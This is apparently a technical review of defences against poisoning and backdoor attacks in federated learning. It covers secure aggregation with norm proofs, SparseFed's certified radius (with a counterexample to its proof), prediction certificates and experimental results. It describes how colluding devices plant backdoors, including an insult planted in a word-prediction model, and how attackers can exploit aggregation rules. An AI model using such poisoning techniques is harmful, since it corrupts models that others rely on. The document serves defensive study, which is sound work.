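An update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct training examples from a device's gradient. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

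A common method uses random masks that cancel. Suppose three devices hold the numbers 3, 5 and 1. Devices one and two agree on a secret random number, 40, devices one and three agree on 7, and devices two and three on 12. In each pair, the device with the lower number adds the secret and the other subtracts it. They send

$$3 + 40 + 7 = 50, \qquad 5 - 40 + 12 = -23, \qquad 1 - 7 - 12 = -18,$$

and the server adds these up to get 9, the correct total. Real protocols do this for every entry of the update, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large number so that each masked value looks completely random. They also need a way to remove the leftover masks when a phone loses its connection halfway through.

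SparseFed's momentum, error memory and top-k selection work on this sum without modification. Sketches do too, because they are linear. Panda and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage over Bulyan and similar rules, which have to compare devices with each other. Clipping is the exception. If device three in the example multiplies its number by 100, it sends 81 instead of −18. The server receives 50, −23 and 81 and cannot detect that anything is wrong. Clipping the sum afterwards does not help, because it shrinks the honest contributions by the same factor as the attacker's.

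### Proving that a hidden update is short enough

The remedy is for each device to prove that its update is within the limit without revealing it. Systems differ in the details, but the steps are broadly these:

1. The device clips its own update and rounds the entries to whole numbers.
2. It sends the server a commitment, a short value that fixes the update without disclosing it.
3. It sends the masked update together with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that the masked update matches the commitment and that its length is at most $L$.
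4. The server checks the proofs and acts on any that fail.

A standard commitment to a vector $x$ is

$$C = G_1^{x_1} G_2^{x_2} \cdots G_d^{x_d}\, H^{\rho},$$

where the $G_i$ and $H$ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and $\rho$ is a random number that hides $x$. Finding a different vector with the same $C$ is computationally infeasible. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the vectors, so commitments combine well with secure aggregation.

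The proof also has to limit the size of each entry, because wrap-around arithmetic can make a long vector appear short. If numbers wrap around at 101, the vector $(10, 1)$ has a squared length of $100 + 1 = 101$, which counts as zero. The entry limit could also help SparseFed directly. With $L = 5$ and two attackers among 100 devices, the attackers can push a single parameter by 0.1 per round. If no entry may exceed 0.05, they can push it by only 0.001, which would make it much harder to reach the top k by concentrating on a few parameters. Panda and colleagues did not test this combination, and the limit would also restrict honest updates with a few large entries.

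The server can't shorten a hidden update, so it can only use proofs to reject updates that are too long. Honest devices have to know the limit to stay within it, which means attackers know it too. A threshold that follows the learning rate still works because the server can announce it in advance, but one based on the median length of the current round's updates does not.

Lycklama and colleagues tested such limits on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Without a limit, a single compromised device that multiplied its update by 30 or 100 could plant a backdoor in one round. Length limits of 4 and 5 stopped this even when the attacker adapted to them. Against a device that took part in every round, limits of 1 on the digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 prevented the backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy. Both results are for backdoors on inputs common in honest people's data, such as ordinary sevens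 and green cars.

### What the built systems enforce

Panda and colleagues only outline a proof for SparseFed. The device would commit to its update, prove that it computed the sum of squares correctly and then prove that this sum is at most $L^2$. They estimate, but did not measure, that the main proof would take less than 30 seconds on a recent phone, and that checking the lengths of 100 devices in a single proof would take one megabyte and two milliseconds. Because the lengths are secret, the devices would have to construct that single proof together, although Panda and colleagues write that they need no coordination. A simpler option in the outline is to reveal each device's sum of squares. This leaks a little information, but it would also give the server the lengths it needs to set the next round's threshold.

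Other groups have built working prototypes. RoFL, the system by Lycklama and colleagues, adds length and entry limits to an existing secure aggregation protocol. *EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any check that an operator can write down. ACORN, by Bell and colleagues, has smaller proofs than RoFL. As *OLYMPIA* (2023) explains, it also saves work by having each device exchange masks with only some of the others. The most recent of these systems comes from Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, who also compare it with the rest:

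| System | What it can enforce | When a device cheats | Communication rounds per sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Length and largest entry | The server has to abort | 6 |
| ACORN-detect | Length and largest entry | The server has to abort | 7 |
| ACORN-robust | Length and largest entry | The server removes the device | 9 to 13 with 1,000 devices |
| EIFFeL | Any check | The server removes the update | 4 |
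| Armadillo | Length and largest entry | The server removes the device | 3 |

The server needs to be able to continue a round after a device cheats. If 2 per cent of devices are compromised and each round uses 100 devices, about 87 per cent of rounds contain at least one attacker. If the server has to abort when it receives an invalid proof, attackers could stop all of those rounds by sending one.

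EIFFeL avoids this, but it requires a lot of work from each device. Each device splits its update into secret pieces and sends one to every other device, and the devices check each other's work. With 100 devices, a tenth of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a classifier of handwritten digits to the accuracy it would have had without an attack, taking 2.4 seconds per round. But each device's work grows with the square of the number of devices, so in a round with 1,000 devices, each would do about 100 times as much work. Ma and colleagues consider that infeasible for phones.

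In Armadillo, each device encrypts its update with its own key, and the server can decrypt the sum of the updates using the sum of the keys. A committee of 512 devices holds pieces of every key and gives the server only the sum of the keys. Each key has 256 entries regardless of the model's size, so a committee member's work takes only about 0.08 seconds in a round of 1,000 devices. Armadillo provides the guarantee SparseFed needs, that malicious devices can influence the sum only through updates that respect the limits. This holds up to a tolerated share of attackers, which Ma and colleagues set at 5 per cent for their main parameters.

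Their privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, even if it is curious and colludes with some devices. A server that departed from the protocol could expose an honest device's key. RoFL and ACORN-detect are also claimed to protect privacy against malicious servers, but Ma and colleagues point out that neither has a formal proof of this once the input checks are added.

### What the proofs cost

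Ma and colleagues timed their system on an Apple M4 processor, using a single thread for the device's work. For an update with about 1,000 entries, the length proof took 0.14 seconds and the largest-entry proof 0.38 seconds. For about 16,000 entries, they took 2.06 and 5.83 seconds. In total, a device computed for 1.1 seconds and uploaded 166 kilobytes for the shorter update, and computed for 15 seconds and uploaded 660 kilobytes for the longer one. The server took another 3 to 15 milliseconds per device to check the proofs.

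Waiting for phones takes longer than the cryptography. A protocol that tolerates 10 per cent of devices dropping out in total can lose 3.3 per cent in each of three rounds but only 1.1 per cent in each of nine, so adding rounds also makes the server wait longer in each one. In simulations with 1,000 devices, the server waited 12 seconds per round with Armadillo, which finished in 37 to 55 seconds. With ACORN-robust, it waited at least 22.5 seconds per round, and the protocol took 203 to 341 seconds in total, not counting the server's own work. Bell and colleagues never implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues estimated how much computation it needs from the operations it requires.

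SparseFed's CIFAR-10 model has about 400 times as many parameters as the longest update in the Armadillo tests. If computing time and upload size kept growing in proportion, each device would compute for about 100 minutes and upload 210 megabytes, eight times the size of the unprotected update. Ma and colleagues say they designed the system for small models. Panda and colleagues' estimate of 30 seconds looks optimistic by comparison, though the comparison is rough because they had a different kind of proof in mind.

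Sketches could close part of the gap. A sketch with a tenth as many counters as the model has parameters would cut the proof time to about 10 minutes and the upload to 21 megabytes. The device would then only need to prove that its sketch has a small norm, because the server uses only the sketch.

Secure aggregation can also make updates less precise, because their entries are rounded to whole numbers. Armadillo's test settings limit each entry to between −6 and 6 so that the sum of up to 5,000 updates doesn't wrap around. With 100 devices per round, the same arithmetic has room for entries from about −327 to 327, so smaller rounds allow much finer updates.

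### Stricter checks and two servers

A proof can cover more than length. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the server trains a reference model $w_S$ on clean data of its own, and each device proves that its model $w_i$ is close to it in both distance and direction:

$$\lVert w_i - w_S \rVert \le \tau_e, \qquad \frac{w_i \cdot w_S}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert w_S \rVert} \ge \tau_c .$$

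Checking updates against a reference model leaves an attacker less room than a length limit does, but the server needs clean data that represents everyone. Honest participants whose data differs from the server's could fail the check. Devices also have to download the reference model to build their proofs, so an attacker knows exactly what to stay close to.

Operators can avoid proofs by using two servers. Each device splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one to each server. Neither server can read the update alone, but together they can compute its length or even run a filter. The *Practical Framework* by Zhang and colleagues takes this approach. They report that, before their improvements, a private version of the FLAME filter took 14,840 seconds (about four hours) for one round with ResNet-18 and 32 devices. Most of that time was spent computing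 distances between pairs of devices' updates. They reduce it by first projecting the updates at random onto far fewer dimensions.

SparseFed would need only 32 update lengths, where FLAME needs 496 pairwise distances, so it should take considerably less computation to run on the two servers. The weakness of this setup is that privacy depends on the servers never pooling what they hold, which Ma and colleagues note is hard to ensure when the same organisation owns both.

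### Clipping in deployed systems

Google already clips phones' updates in production when it trains keyboard models with differential privacy, because noise can hide a person's participation only if that person's update has a limited length. Privacy requires only honest phones to clip their updates, since theirs is the data being protected, but a defence against poisoning needs compromised phones to comply too. The norm-proof systems described above, which are meant to enforce this, are research prototypes.

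Many operators may not need secure aggregation. Panda and colleagues write, from their experience in industry, that some deployments do without it because it has high overhead and scales poorly to large numbers of devices. A server that sees individual updates can clip them with very little extra computation. Hospitals and laboratories willing to show their updates to a trusted coordinator could already run SparseFed this way.

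Another option for phones is Google's newest design, in which the sealed hardware that computes the updates can also clip them without any proof from the phone.

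## What the certified radius proves

Experiments show how well a defence works against the attacks someone tried. Panda and colleagues also prove a theorem about SparseFed to cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. Given a limit on how much attackers can add to the aggregate in each round, the theorem limits how far they can move the finished model. Panda and colleagues call this second limit a certified radius.

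The theorem compares two training runs that start from the same parameters. In every round the server picks the same devices in both runs, and the devices use the same examples. Nobody attacks the first run, whose parameters after round $t$ are $\theta_t$. Attackers interfere with every round of the second, whose parameters are $\theta'_t$. The gap between the runs is the sum of the absolute differences,

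$$E_t = \lVert \theta'_t - \theta_t \rVert_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lvert \theta'_{t,i} - \theta_{t,i} \rvert .$$

A number $R$ is a certified radius if $E_T \le R$ after the last round $T$, whatever the attackers do within their limit. The sum is the $\ell_1$ norm, which can be much larger than the Euclidean length that clipping controls. For a vector with $d$ equal entries, the $\ell_1$ norm is $\sqrt{d}$ times the Euclidean length.

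### How honest devices change the gap

The attackers' updates are only one source of the gap between the two models. Once the models differ, honest devices compute their gradients at different parameters and so send different updates in the two runs, which can shrink or widen the gap.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter and a learning rate of 0.1, and attackers add 1 to the aggregate in every round. In the first case, the honest devices' loss is $5\theta^2$, which has its minimum at zero, where training starts. The parameter stays at zero in the unpoisoned run, but the attackers move it to 0.1 in the first round of the poisoned run. In the next round the honest gradient is $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, which cancels the attackers' push of 1, so the gap between the two runs stays at 0.1 however long the attack lasts.

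If the loss is instead $-5\theta^2$, the bowl becomes a hill. The unpoisoned run again stays at zero, which is now the top. But once the attackers move the poisoned run off the top, honest training carries it further down the slope. Each round, the gap between the runs doubles and the attackers add another 0.1, so it grows from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.7. A neural network's loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so both responses can occur.

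### Bounding the honest response

Panda and colleagues limit this response with an assumption about how fast gradients can change. Let $G_i(\theta)$ be entry $i$ of the honest aggregate at parameters $\theta$. Training is coordinate-wise Lipschitz with constant $c$ if, for every entry and every pair of models,

$$\lvert G_i(\theta') - G_i(\theta) \rvert \le c\, \lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_1 .$$

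If the absolute changes to the parameters sum to 1, no entry of the gradient changes by more than $c$. For a smooth loss, $c$ is the largest absolute second derivative over all pairs of parameters and all possible models.

The bowl and the hill both have $c = 10$ because the constant limits the size of the honest response but not its direction. Anyone who relies on it in a proof therefore has to treat every loss as a hill.

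The SparseFed paper derives $c$ only for a one-layer classifier with inputs between 0 and 1. For class $i$ and input $x_j$, the gradient is $x_j(p_i - y_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Apart from its sign, each second derivative is the product of two inputs and either $p_i(1-p_i)$ or $p_i p_k$ for two different classes. The inputs are at most 1 and both probability terms are at most $\tfrac14$, so $c = \tfrac14$. The paper gives no value of $c$ for the much deeper networks used in its experiments.

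### The theorem

For a run with learning rates $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_T$, the theorem states that

$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + wc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma)$$

is a certified radius, where

- $\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates;
- $w = \min(d, 2k)$;
- $\rho$ is the most that attackers can add to the aggregate in any round, in the $\ell_1$ norm;
- $\gamma$ is the greatest $\ell_1$ distance between the aggregate the server receives and the change it makes, before the learning rate.

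The proof follows the gap through one round:

1. The server changes at most $k$ parameters in each run. The two changes can therefore differ on at most $2k$ parameters, or on all $d$ if that is fewer.
2. On those parameters, the proof replaces the change the server made with the aggregate it received. This costs at most $\gamma$ in each run, or $2\gamma$ in total.
3. The attackers account for at most $\rho$ of the difference between the two aggregates. The rest is the honest response, which is at most $cE_{t-1}$ on each of the $w$ parameters.

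Multiplying by the learning rate and adding the old gap gives the recursion

$$E_t \le (1 + wc\lambda_t)\,E_{t-1} + \lambda_t(\rho + 2\gamma).$$

Sparsification helps in the first term. Without top-k, the honest response can widen the gap on all $d$ parameters, so $w = d$. On the CIFAR-10 model with $k = 1{,}000$, top-k cuts $w$ from about 6.57 million to 2,000. Sparsification hurts in the second term, because $\gamma$ would be zero if the server applied the whole aggregate. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the single-round bound is better without sparsification, but they defend it on the grounds that the first term compounds over the whole run.

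They bound $\gamma$ by twice the limit on the error memory, where $\omega$ is again the largest fraction of the absolute mass that top-k discards in a round:

$$\gamma = 2L\sqrt{d}\cdot\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

Half of this covers entries that top-k leaves out in the current round, and the other half covers entries already in the memory. A smaller $k$ therefore lowers $w$ but raises $\gamma$.

The proof leaves out momentum and assumes that the server applies the learning rate after clipping. If devices apply it before sending their updates, the second term of the recursion loses its factor $\lambda_t$, and the attackers' total push grows with the number of rounds instead of with $\Lambda$.

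### The last step of the proof

The recursion is sound, but the formula for $R$ does not follow from it. To get from one to the other, the preprint's appendix uses Bernoulli's inequality in the form

$$1 + wc\lambda_t \le (1 + wc)^{\lambda_t}.$$

This holds for learning rates of 1 or more, but the inequality reverses for rates between 0 and 1. The rate never exceeded 0.2 in the CIFAR-10 experiments or 0.01 on FEMNIST, so the step fails in every round with a positive rate. The counterexamples and the repair below are not from the paper.

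The one-parameter hill is a counterexample. It has $wc = 10$, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\rho = 1$. With $k = d = 1$ the server leaves nothing out, so $\gamma = 0$. The true gap then equals the right-hand side of the recursion in every round.

| Rounds | True gap | Stated radius | Repaired radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.323 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.616 | 6.03 |
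| 10 | 102.3 | 11 | 22,026 |

In round three, the gap exceeds the certified radius, which is supposed to bound it. This also happens in larger models without sparsification. If every entry of the gradient equals $-c$ times the sum of the parameters, and the attackers push all parameters upwards, the gap again follows the recursion exactly.

The version with top-k fails too. If we add a second parameter that no device changes and set $k = 1$, top-k still discards no changes, but $w$ is now 2, so $wc = 20$. After four rounds the gap is 1.5, which exceeds the stated radius of $0.4 \times 21^{0.4} \approx 1.35$.

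A change of units also exposes the problem. Doubling every learning rate and halving every gradient leaves training unchanged, so a correct bound should not change either. The recursion stays the same because $c$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ all halve as the learning rates double. But the stated growth factor changes from $(1 + wc)^{\Lambda}$ to $(1 + wc/2)^{2\Lambda}$, which is larger.

The repair is to use $1 + x \le e^x$, which holds for every $x$. The rest of the induction then goes through and gives

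$$R = \Lambda\, e^{wc\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma).$$

This radius is valid but loose, as the last column of the table shows. An operator can compute a tighter radius by running the recursion round by round. The appendix's procedure does this and avoids the faulty step, but it adds $\gamma$ each round where the proof requires $2\gamma$.

### How large the radius is

The theorem guarantees little under the CIFAR-10 settings. The learning rate rose to 0.2 and fell back, averaging about 0.1. Over 2,400 rounds, this gives $\Lambda = 240$.

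The paper uses two different norms for $\rho$. It sets $\rho = pL$, the limit set by clipping, which is 0.1 for two attackers among 100 devices at $L = 5$. This limit is a Euclidean length, but the paper's definition of a poisoned run measures $\rho$ in the $\ell_1$ norm, where the same shift in the aggregate can be up to $\sqrt{d} \approx 2{,}563$ times as large, or about 256. If the two compromised devices send honest updates in the unpoisoned run, replacing those updates can shift the aggregate by twice as much.

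Even a $\rho$ of 256 covers only rounds with up to two attackers, but the theorem requires a limit that holds in every round. If 2 per cent of devices were compromised, about two rounds in a run of 2,400 would have eight or more attackers among their 100 devices. Eight attackers raise $\rho$ to about 1,000.

If top-k discards half of the absolute mass, the sparsification error term $2\gamma$ is about 51,000, some 200 times the push of two attackers. Discarding only half is optimistic for $k = 1{,}000$, since 0.015 per cent of the parameters would have to hold half of the mass. If top-k discards 90 per cent, $2\gamma$ is about 461,000.

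The next table assumes that $\rho = 256$, $c = \tfrac14$ and half of the mass is discarded, although that value of $c$ applies only to a one-layer network. The growth factor multiplies $\Lambda(\rho + 2\gamma)$ in the theorem. The last row gives the product of the recursion's factors $1 + wc\lambda_t$ over the whole run.

| Quantity | SparseFed, $k = 1{,}000$ | Clipping alone |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho + 2\gamma$ | 51,500 | 256 |
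| Growth factor in the stated theorem | $10^{648}$ | $10^{1{,}492}$ |
| Growth factor from the recursion | about $10^{3{,}800}$ | about $10^{12{,}200}$ |

As Panda and colleagues argue, sparsification greatly improves the bound. They measured a distance of 31,000 between the poisoned and unpoisoned SparseFed models, and they present their measured distances as verification of the theory. But no experiment could have produced a distance anywhere near these bounds.

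Clipping alone rules out such distances, without any assumption about gradients. An aggregate of clipped updates has an $\ell_1$ norm of at most $L\sqrt{d}$, about 12,800. If top-k discards half of the mass, the memory holds at most another 12,800, so the server can release at most 25,600 in one round. Multiplying this by $\Lambda = 240$ gives a limit of 6.15 million on each run's total movement, so two runs that start at the same point can end at most 12.3 million apart.

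The certified radius cannot improve on this simple limit at that discard rate, even if honest devices do not respond to the attack at all. With $c = 0$, the growth factor is 1 and the radius is $240 \times 51{,}500$, or about 12.4 million. The theorem improves on the limit only if top-k discards less than half of the mass and $c$ is tiny. Keeping the repaired growth factor below 3 at $k = 1{,}000$ requires a $c$ of about 1/480,000, which is 120,000 times smaller than a quarter.

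The bound is still too large to be useful for the simple model for which $c = \tfrac14$ holds. With the same learning rates and only one parameter changed per round, the recursion gives a growth factor of about $10^{50}$. The factor is this large because the recursion assumes that every loss curves downward, so that honest training pushes the poisoned and clean models further apart, and this effect compounds over 2,400 rounds. A useful certificate would need to account for honest devices' updates pulling a poisoned model back toward the clean one.

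### Close parameters and correct predictions

Even a small radius would not by itself certify that a particular answer stays the same. Consider a classifier with two parameters that answers "cat" when $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. With parameters $(1, -0.99)$, the input $(1, 1)$ scores 0.01, so lowering either parameter by 0.02 changes the answer from cat to dog. The input $(1, 0)$ scores 1, so its answer changes only if the first parameter falls by at least 1. A radius of 0.5 would therefore certify the second answer but not the first.

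The link between $\ell_1$ distance and a model's answers is even weaker in a deep network, because each parameter's effect on the output depends on all the others. An attacker who shifts one important parameter by 5 creates an $\ell_1$ gap of only 5, while shifting all 6.57 million parameters by 0.001 creates a gap of about 6,600 and might change no answers.

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) points out that attackers could still greatly reduce the accuracy of models trained under earlier robust aggregation rules, even though those rules came with bounds on parameters. A certificate on predictions instead guarantees that the model's prediction for a given input stays the same under any permitted attack.

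#### Certifying answers with noise

Adding noise to the finished model is one way to relate a change in its parameters to a change in its predictions. In *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the server clips the model's parameters after each round and adds Gaussian noise to them. After the last round, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among their predictions for each input. If the poisoned and unpoisoned models are close compared with the noise, their noisy copies are hard to tell apart, so the votes must be similar too.

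A standard result on Gaussian noise makes this exact. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies choose the winning answer, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each parameter, and poisoning moves the model by a Euclidean distance $\delta$. The winning share then cannot fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An answer with 99 per cent of the votes keeps its majority as long as $\delta$ is less than about $2.3\sigma$.

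Applying this to SparseFed would require far too much noise. The measured $\ell_1$ distance of 31,000 over 6.57 million parameters corresponds to a Euclidean distance of at least 12. Even if an operator knew that no attack could exceed the measured distance, they would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 5 to each parameter. That is about 200 times the noise that lowered accuracy by about 20 points in Panda and colleagues' tests.

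The CRFL certificate also covers a narrower kind of attacker. All compromised devices must attack in the same single round and behave honestly in the others. They may scale up their updates, but they have to compute them by training on backdoored examples, and the certificate holds only if the changes to those examples are small enough. SparseFed's theorem allows any malicious change smaller than $\rho$ in every round. CRFL's guarantee about the model's answers is therefore stronger, but it applies to a much more restricted attacker. CRFL's experiments used handwritten characters and financial data.

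Differential privacy is a related approach. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2022) studies how differential privacy guarantees relate to certified robustness against poisoning.

#### Certifying answers by voting

Cao and colleagues avoid parameters by training many separate models, each on a small random group of devices, and taking a vote among their predictions. Suppose ten hospitals train one model for every possible group of three, which makes 120 models. One malicious hospital would help train 36 of them. At worst, it switches all 36 votes from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 72. Any answer that leads by more than 72 votes is therefore safe, whatever the hospital sends.

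In general, let $n$ be the number of devices, $s$ the size of each group and $m$ the number of malicious devices. If the winning answer has a share $p_1$ of the votes and the runner-up has $p_2$, the answer is safe when

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} .$$

The fraction on the right is the share of groups with no malicious member. Cao and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the individual models are trained.

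Training every possible model soon becomes impossible, since 100 devices can form about 17 trillion groups of ten. Cao and colleagues therefore train a random sample of the models and use statistical confidence bounds for the vote shares. In a test on handwritten digits, they spread the training images evenly over 1,000 devices and trained 500 models on ten devices each. With 20 malicious devices, the system's certified accuracy was 88 per cent, meaning that it provably classifies at least that share of test images correctly however those devices behave.

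Panda and colleagues object that this method does not scale to large populations of phones, and the formula supports this objection. A lead cannot exceed 100 per cent of the votes, so more than half of the groups must be free of attackers. If 2 per cent of a large population is compromised, a group of $s$ devices is free of attackers with probability $0.98^s$, which drops below one half at $s = 35$. Each model could therefore learn from at most 34 devices. In the CIFAR-10 set-up, where each device holds five images, that would be 170 images per model.

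## How well the defence did in experiments

The evidence for SparseFed comes from experiments, because the certified radius is too large to be useful. Panda and colleagues ran the main experiments on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes).

On every dataset except FEMNIST, each simulated device held a few images from a single class. Each round used 100 devices. The attackers controlled 2 per cent of devices, colluded, and were active throughout training. They used projected gradient descent to build updates meant to make the model give randomly chosen wrong labels to 500 test images.

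FEMNIST is already divided by writer. Panda and colleagues split each writer's characters among nine or ten devices so that each device would take part only once, as a phone might. This gave 35,000 devices, of which attackers controlled 1,000. With 35 devices per round, a round contained one attacker on average, and about a quarter of rounds contained two or more who could collude. Here the attackers wanted the model to read handwritten 7s as 1s, and the test set had about 3,000 images of 7s.

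The attack accuracies were as follows. Every defence in the table also clips updates.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | Model did not train |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | Model did not train |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

Some of the remaining attack accuracy is due to chance. With ten classes, the attackers pick one of nine wrong labels at random for each image, so an unattacked model that mislabels 20 per cent of images would match the attackers' labels on about 2.2 per cent. Compared with chance, the attackers gained almost nothing on Fashion-MNIST and about a dozen of their 500 images on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong labels per image, so chance accounts for at most 1 per cent. The 23 per cent there is a partial success for the attackers,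 about 110 images more than chance would produce.

Panda and colleagues also measured the $\ell_1$ distance between each poisoned model and an unpoisoned one.

| Defence | Distance on CIFAR-10 | Distance on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 73,000 | 40,000 |
| Trimmed mean | 64,000 | 41,000 |
| Bulyan | 68,000 | 39,000 |
| SparseFed | 31,000 | 16,000 |

SparseFed's distances are less than half of any other method's, but this is weaker evidence than the attack accuracies. SparseFed changes far fewer parameters than the other methods, so two of its models would probably be closer together even without an attacker. Panda and colleagues do not report the distance between two unattacked runs, which would test this. Distance also predicts an attack's success poorly. On CIFAR-10, Bulyan's distance was only 7 per cent below that of clipping alone, but its attack accuracy was 64 percentage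 points lower.

In another test on Fashion-MNIST, the attackers tried to ruin the model by sending arbitrary updates of the maximum permitted length. SparseFed finished with a test error of 20 per cent, while trimmed mean and Bulyan finished at 90 per cent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The comparison did not include clipping alone, so it does not show how much of the protection came from top-k.

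### Why the rival rules failed

Panda and colleagues compared SparseFed with four older aggregation rules:

- Krum keeps the single update closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the rest.
- The coordinate median replaces the average of each parameter's entries with their median.
- Trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest entries for each parameter and averages the others, where $f$ is the number of attackers the operator expects.
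- Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then takes their trimmed mean.

With Krum or the median, the CIFAR-10 model failed to train even when there were no attackers, and its accuracy stayed at 10 per cent. Krum trains on one device's data per round, which here meant five images of one class. The median fails because it can be far from the mean on non-IID data. If only the ten devices with cat pictures send updates that would raise a parameter and the other 90 send roughly zero, the median is roughly zero and the model does not learn from the cat pictures.

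Trimmed mean relies on attackers sending extreme values, but the attackers' updates were close to zero on most parameters, so the rule mostly trimmed honest entries. Bulyan has trouble with collusion because it compares updates by distance, which makes identical updates look typical. Bulyan with clipping held attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10 per cent against 100 attackers who did not collude, but attack accuracy reached 92.6 per cent against 200 who did, in one of the paper's two sets of results.

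Trimmed mean and Bulyan also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With $f = 2$, they reached 80.8 and 80.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 90 per cent without a defence. SparseFed loses about as much accuracy at $k = 1{,}000$. But $f = 2$ is too low for this set-up, since about a third of the rounds contain more than two attackers. With $f = 5$, accuracy fell to 77.4 per cent for trimmed mean and 71.1 per cent for Bulyan, and with $f = 10$ it fell to 23.5 per cent for Bulyan. SparseFed does not use $f$, though its operator has to choose $k$.

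These failures depend heavily on the data. Giving each device five images of one class is about the hardest case for any rule that relies on agreement between devices, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that real devices may hold more varied data.

### Figures that disagree

The SparseFed paper contains several conflicting numbers. For example, Panda and colleagues give 100,000 devices for CIFAR-10 in the main text but 10,000 in the appendix. The smaller number must be right, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and each device held five.

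The conflict over attack accuracy matters more. All three defences do worse in an appendix table for CIFAR-10 with 200 attackers among 10,000 devices, which gives an attack accuracy of 25.6 per cent instead of 4.6 for SparseFed, 100 instead of 44.6 for trimmed mean, and 92.6 instead of 36.2 for Bulyan. The main table's CIFAR-100 figures for trimmed mean and Bulyan also exactly match those in another appendix table for CIFAR-10 with the scaled threshold, so at least one table is probably mislabelled.

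A third appendix result suggests where the 25.6 per cent comes from. When devices sent raw gradients and the server applied the learning rate, attack accuracy against SparseFed was 5.6 per cent, which Panda and colleagues describe as a decrease of 20 points. The decrease must therefore be from 25.6 per cent, measured when devices applied the learning rate before uploading, as phones normally do. The 4.6 per cent in the main table is close to the raw-gradient result and may also come from sending raw gradients.

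If so, an operator whose devices send ordinary updates should expect these attackers to succeed on about a quarter of their images. That is far better than clipping alone, which let them succeed on all 500. Sketched uploads, which make it practical to send raw gradients, would also be more useful as a defence than the main results suggest.

The FEMNIST figures vary less. When the attackers tried to make the model read 7s as 1s, attack accuracy with SparseFed was 2.9 per cent in the main table and 1.95 per cent in the appendix. When they targeted the digits 4 and 9 instead, attack accuracy was 6.7 per cent with SparseFed and again 100 per cent with clipping alone.

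### Attackers who know the defence

An attack designed for one defence may fail against another even if the second is weak. Panda and colleagues therefore gave some attackers a perfect forecast of the top k. The forecast barely helped, and test accuracy was about 77 per cent with or without it. But these attackers planned only one round at a time, so they did not exploit the error memory.

In the word-prediction test, which copied the Reddit set-up of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attackers planted an insult about the people of Athens. This backdoor faded faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone. Both defences clipped at 3, the lowest threshold that did not reduce accuracy.

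The backdoor also took hold slightly faster with SparseFed, which Panda and colleagues attribute to the untuned $k$. The fading is more impressive because few honest users write about Athens, so few honest updates directly oppose such a backdoor. But Panda and colleagues show this for only one sentence and leave a detailed study to later work.

### Whether a simple norm limit is enough

SparseFed is worth its extra complexity only if clipping alone is inadequate, and researchers disagree about whether it is. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that simple limits on update length largely suffice in production systems, chiefly against attacks meant to ruin the model. Researchers who design backdoors think clipping is not enough. Panda and colleagues' attacks reached 100 per cent accuracy despite clipping on every image dataset they tried.

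The results differ partly because attackers have different goals. An attacker who wants to ruin a model has to outweigh the honest devices on parameters they are actively training, which is hard when clipping limits the length of each update. A backdoor needs only a small change that honest training does not undo. The edge-case attack, published by other researchers in 2020, uses inputs that rarely occur in honest users' data, such as digits from old Swedish documents. The attackers also keep their updates within the norm limit, so clipping has no effect on them.

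Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *SoK*, a benchmark study, that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered only small numbers of malicious devices. Small numbers may be realistic, though. With a clipping bound of $L = 5$, a single attacker can move the average by at most 0.0008 in the rounds of 6,500 phones that Google used for its Japanese keyboard. Two attackers among 100 devices can move it by 0.1, but the same shift in Google's rounds would take 130 compromised phones every round.

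How hard it is to get 130 compromised phones into a round depends on how the server picks phones. If it picks at random from 35.5 million, an attacker needs to control about 710,000 of them to have an average of 130 per round. Panda and colleagues argue that an attacker could get by with far fewer if those phones faked the conditions for selection, such as being idle and plugged in, and so were picked in every round. They did not test this on a real system, and it would be harder if the server limited how often each phone takes part.

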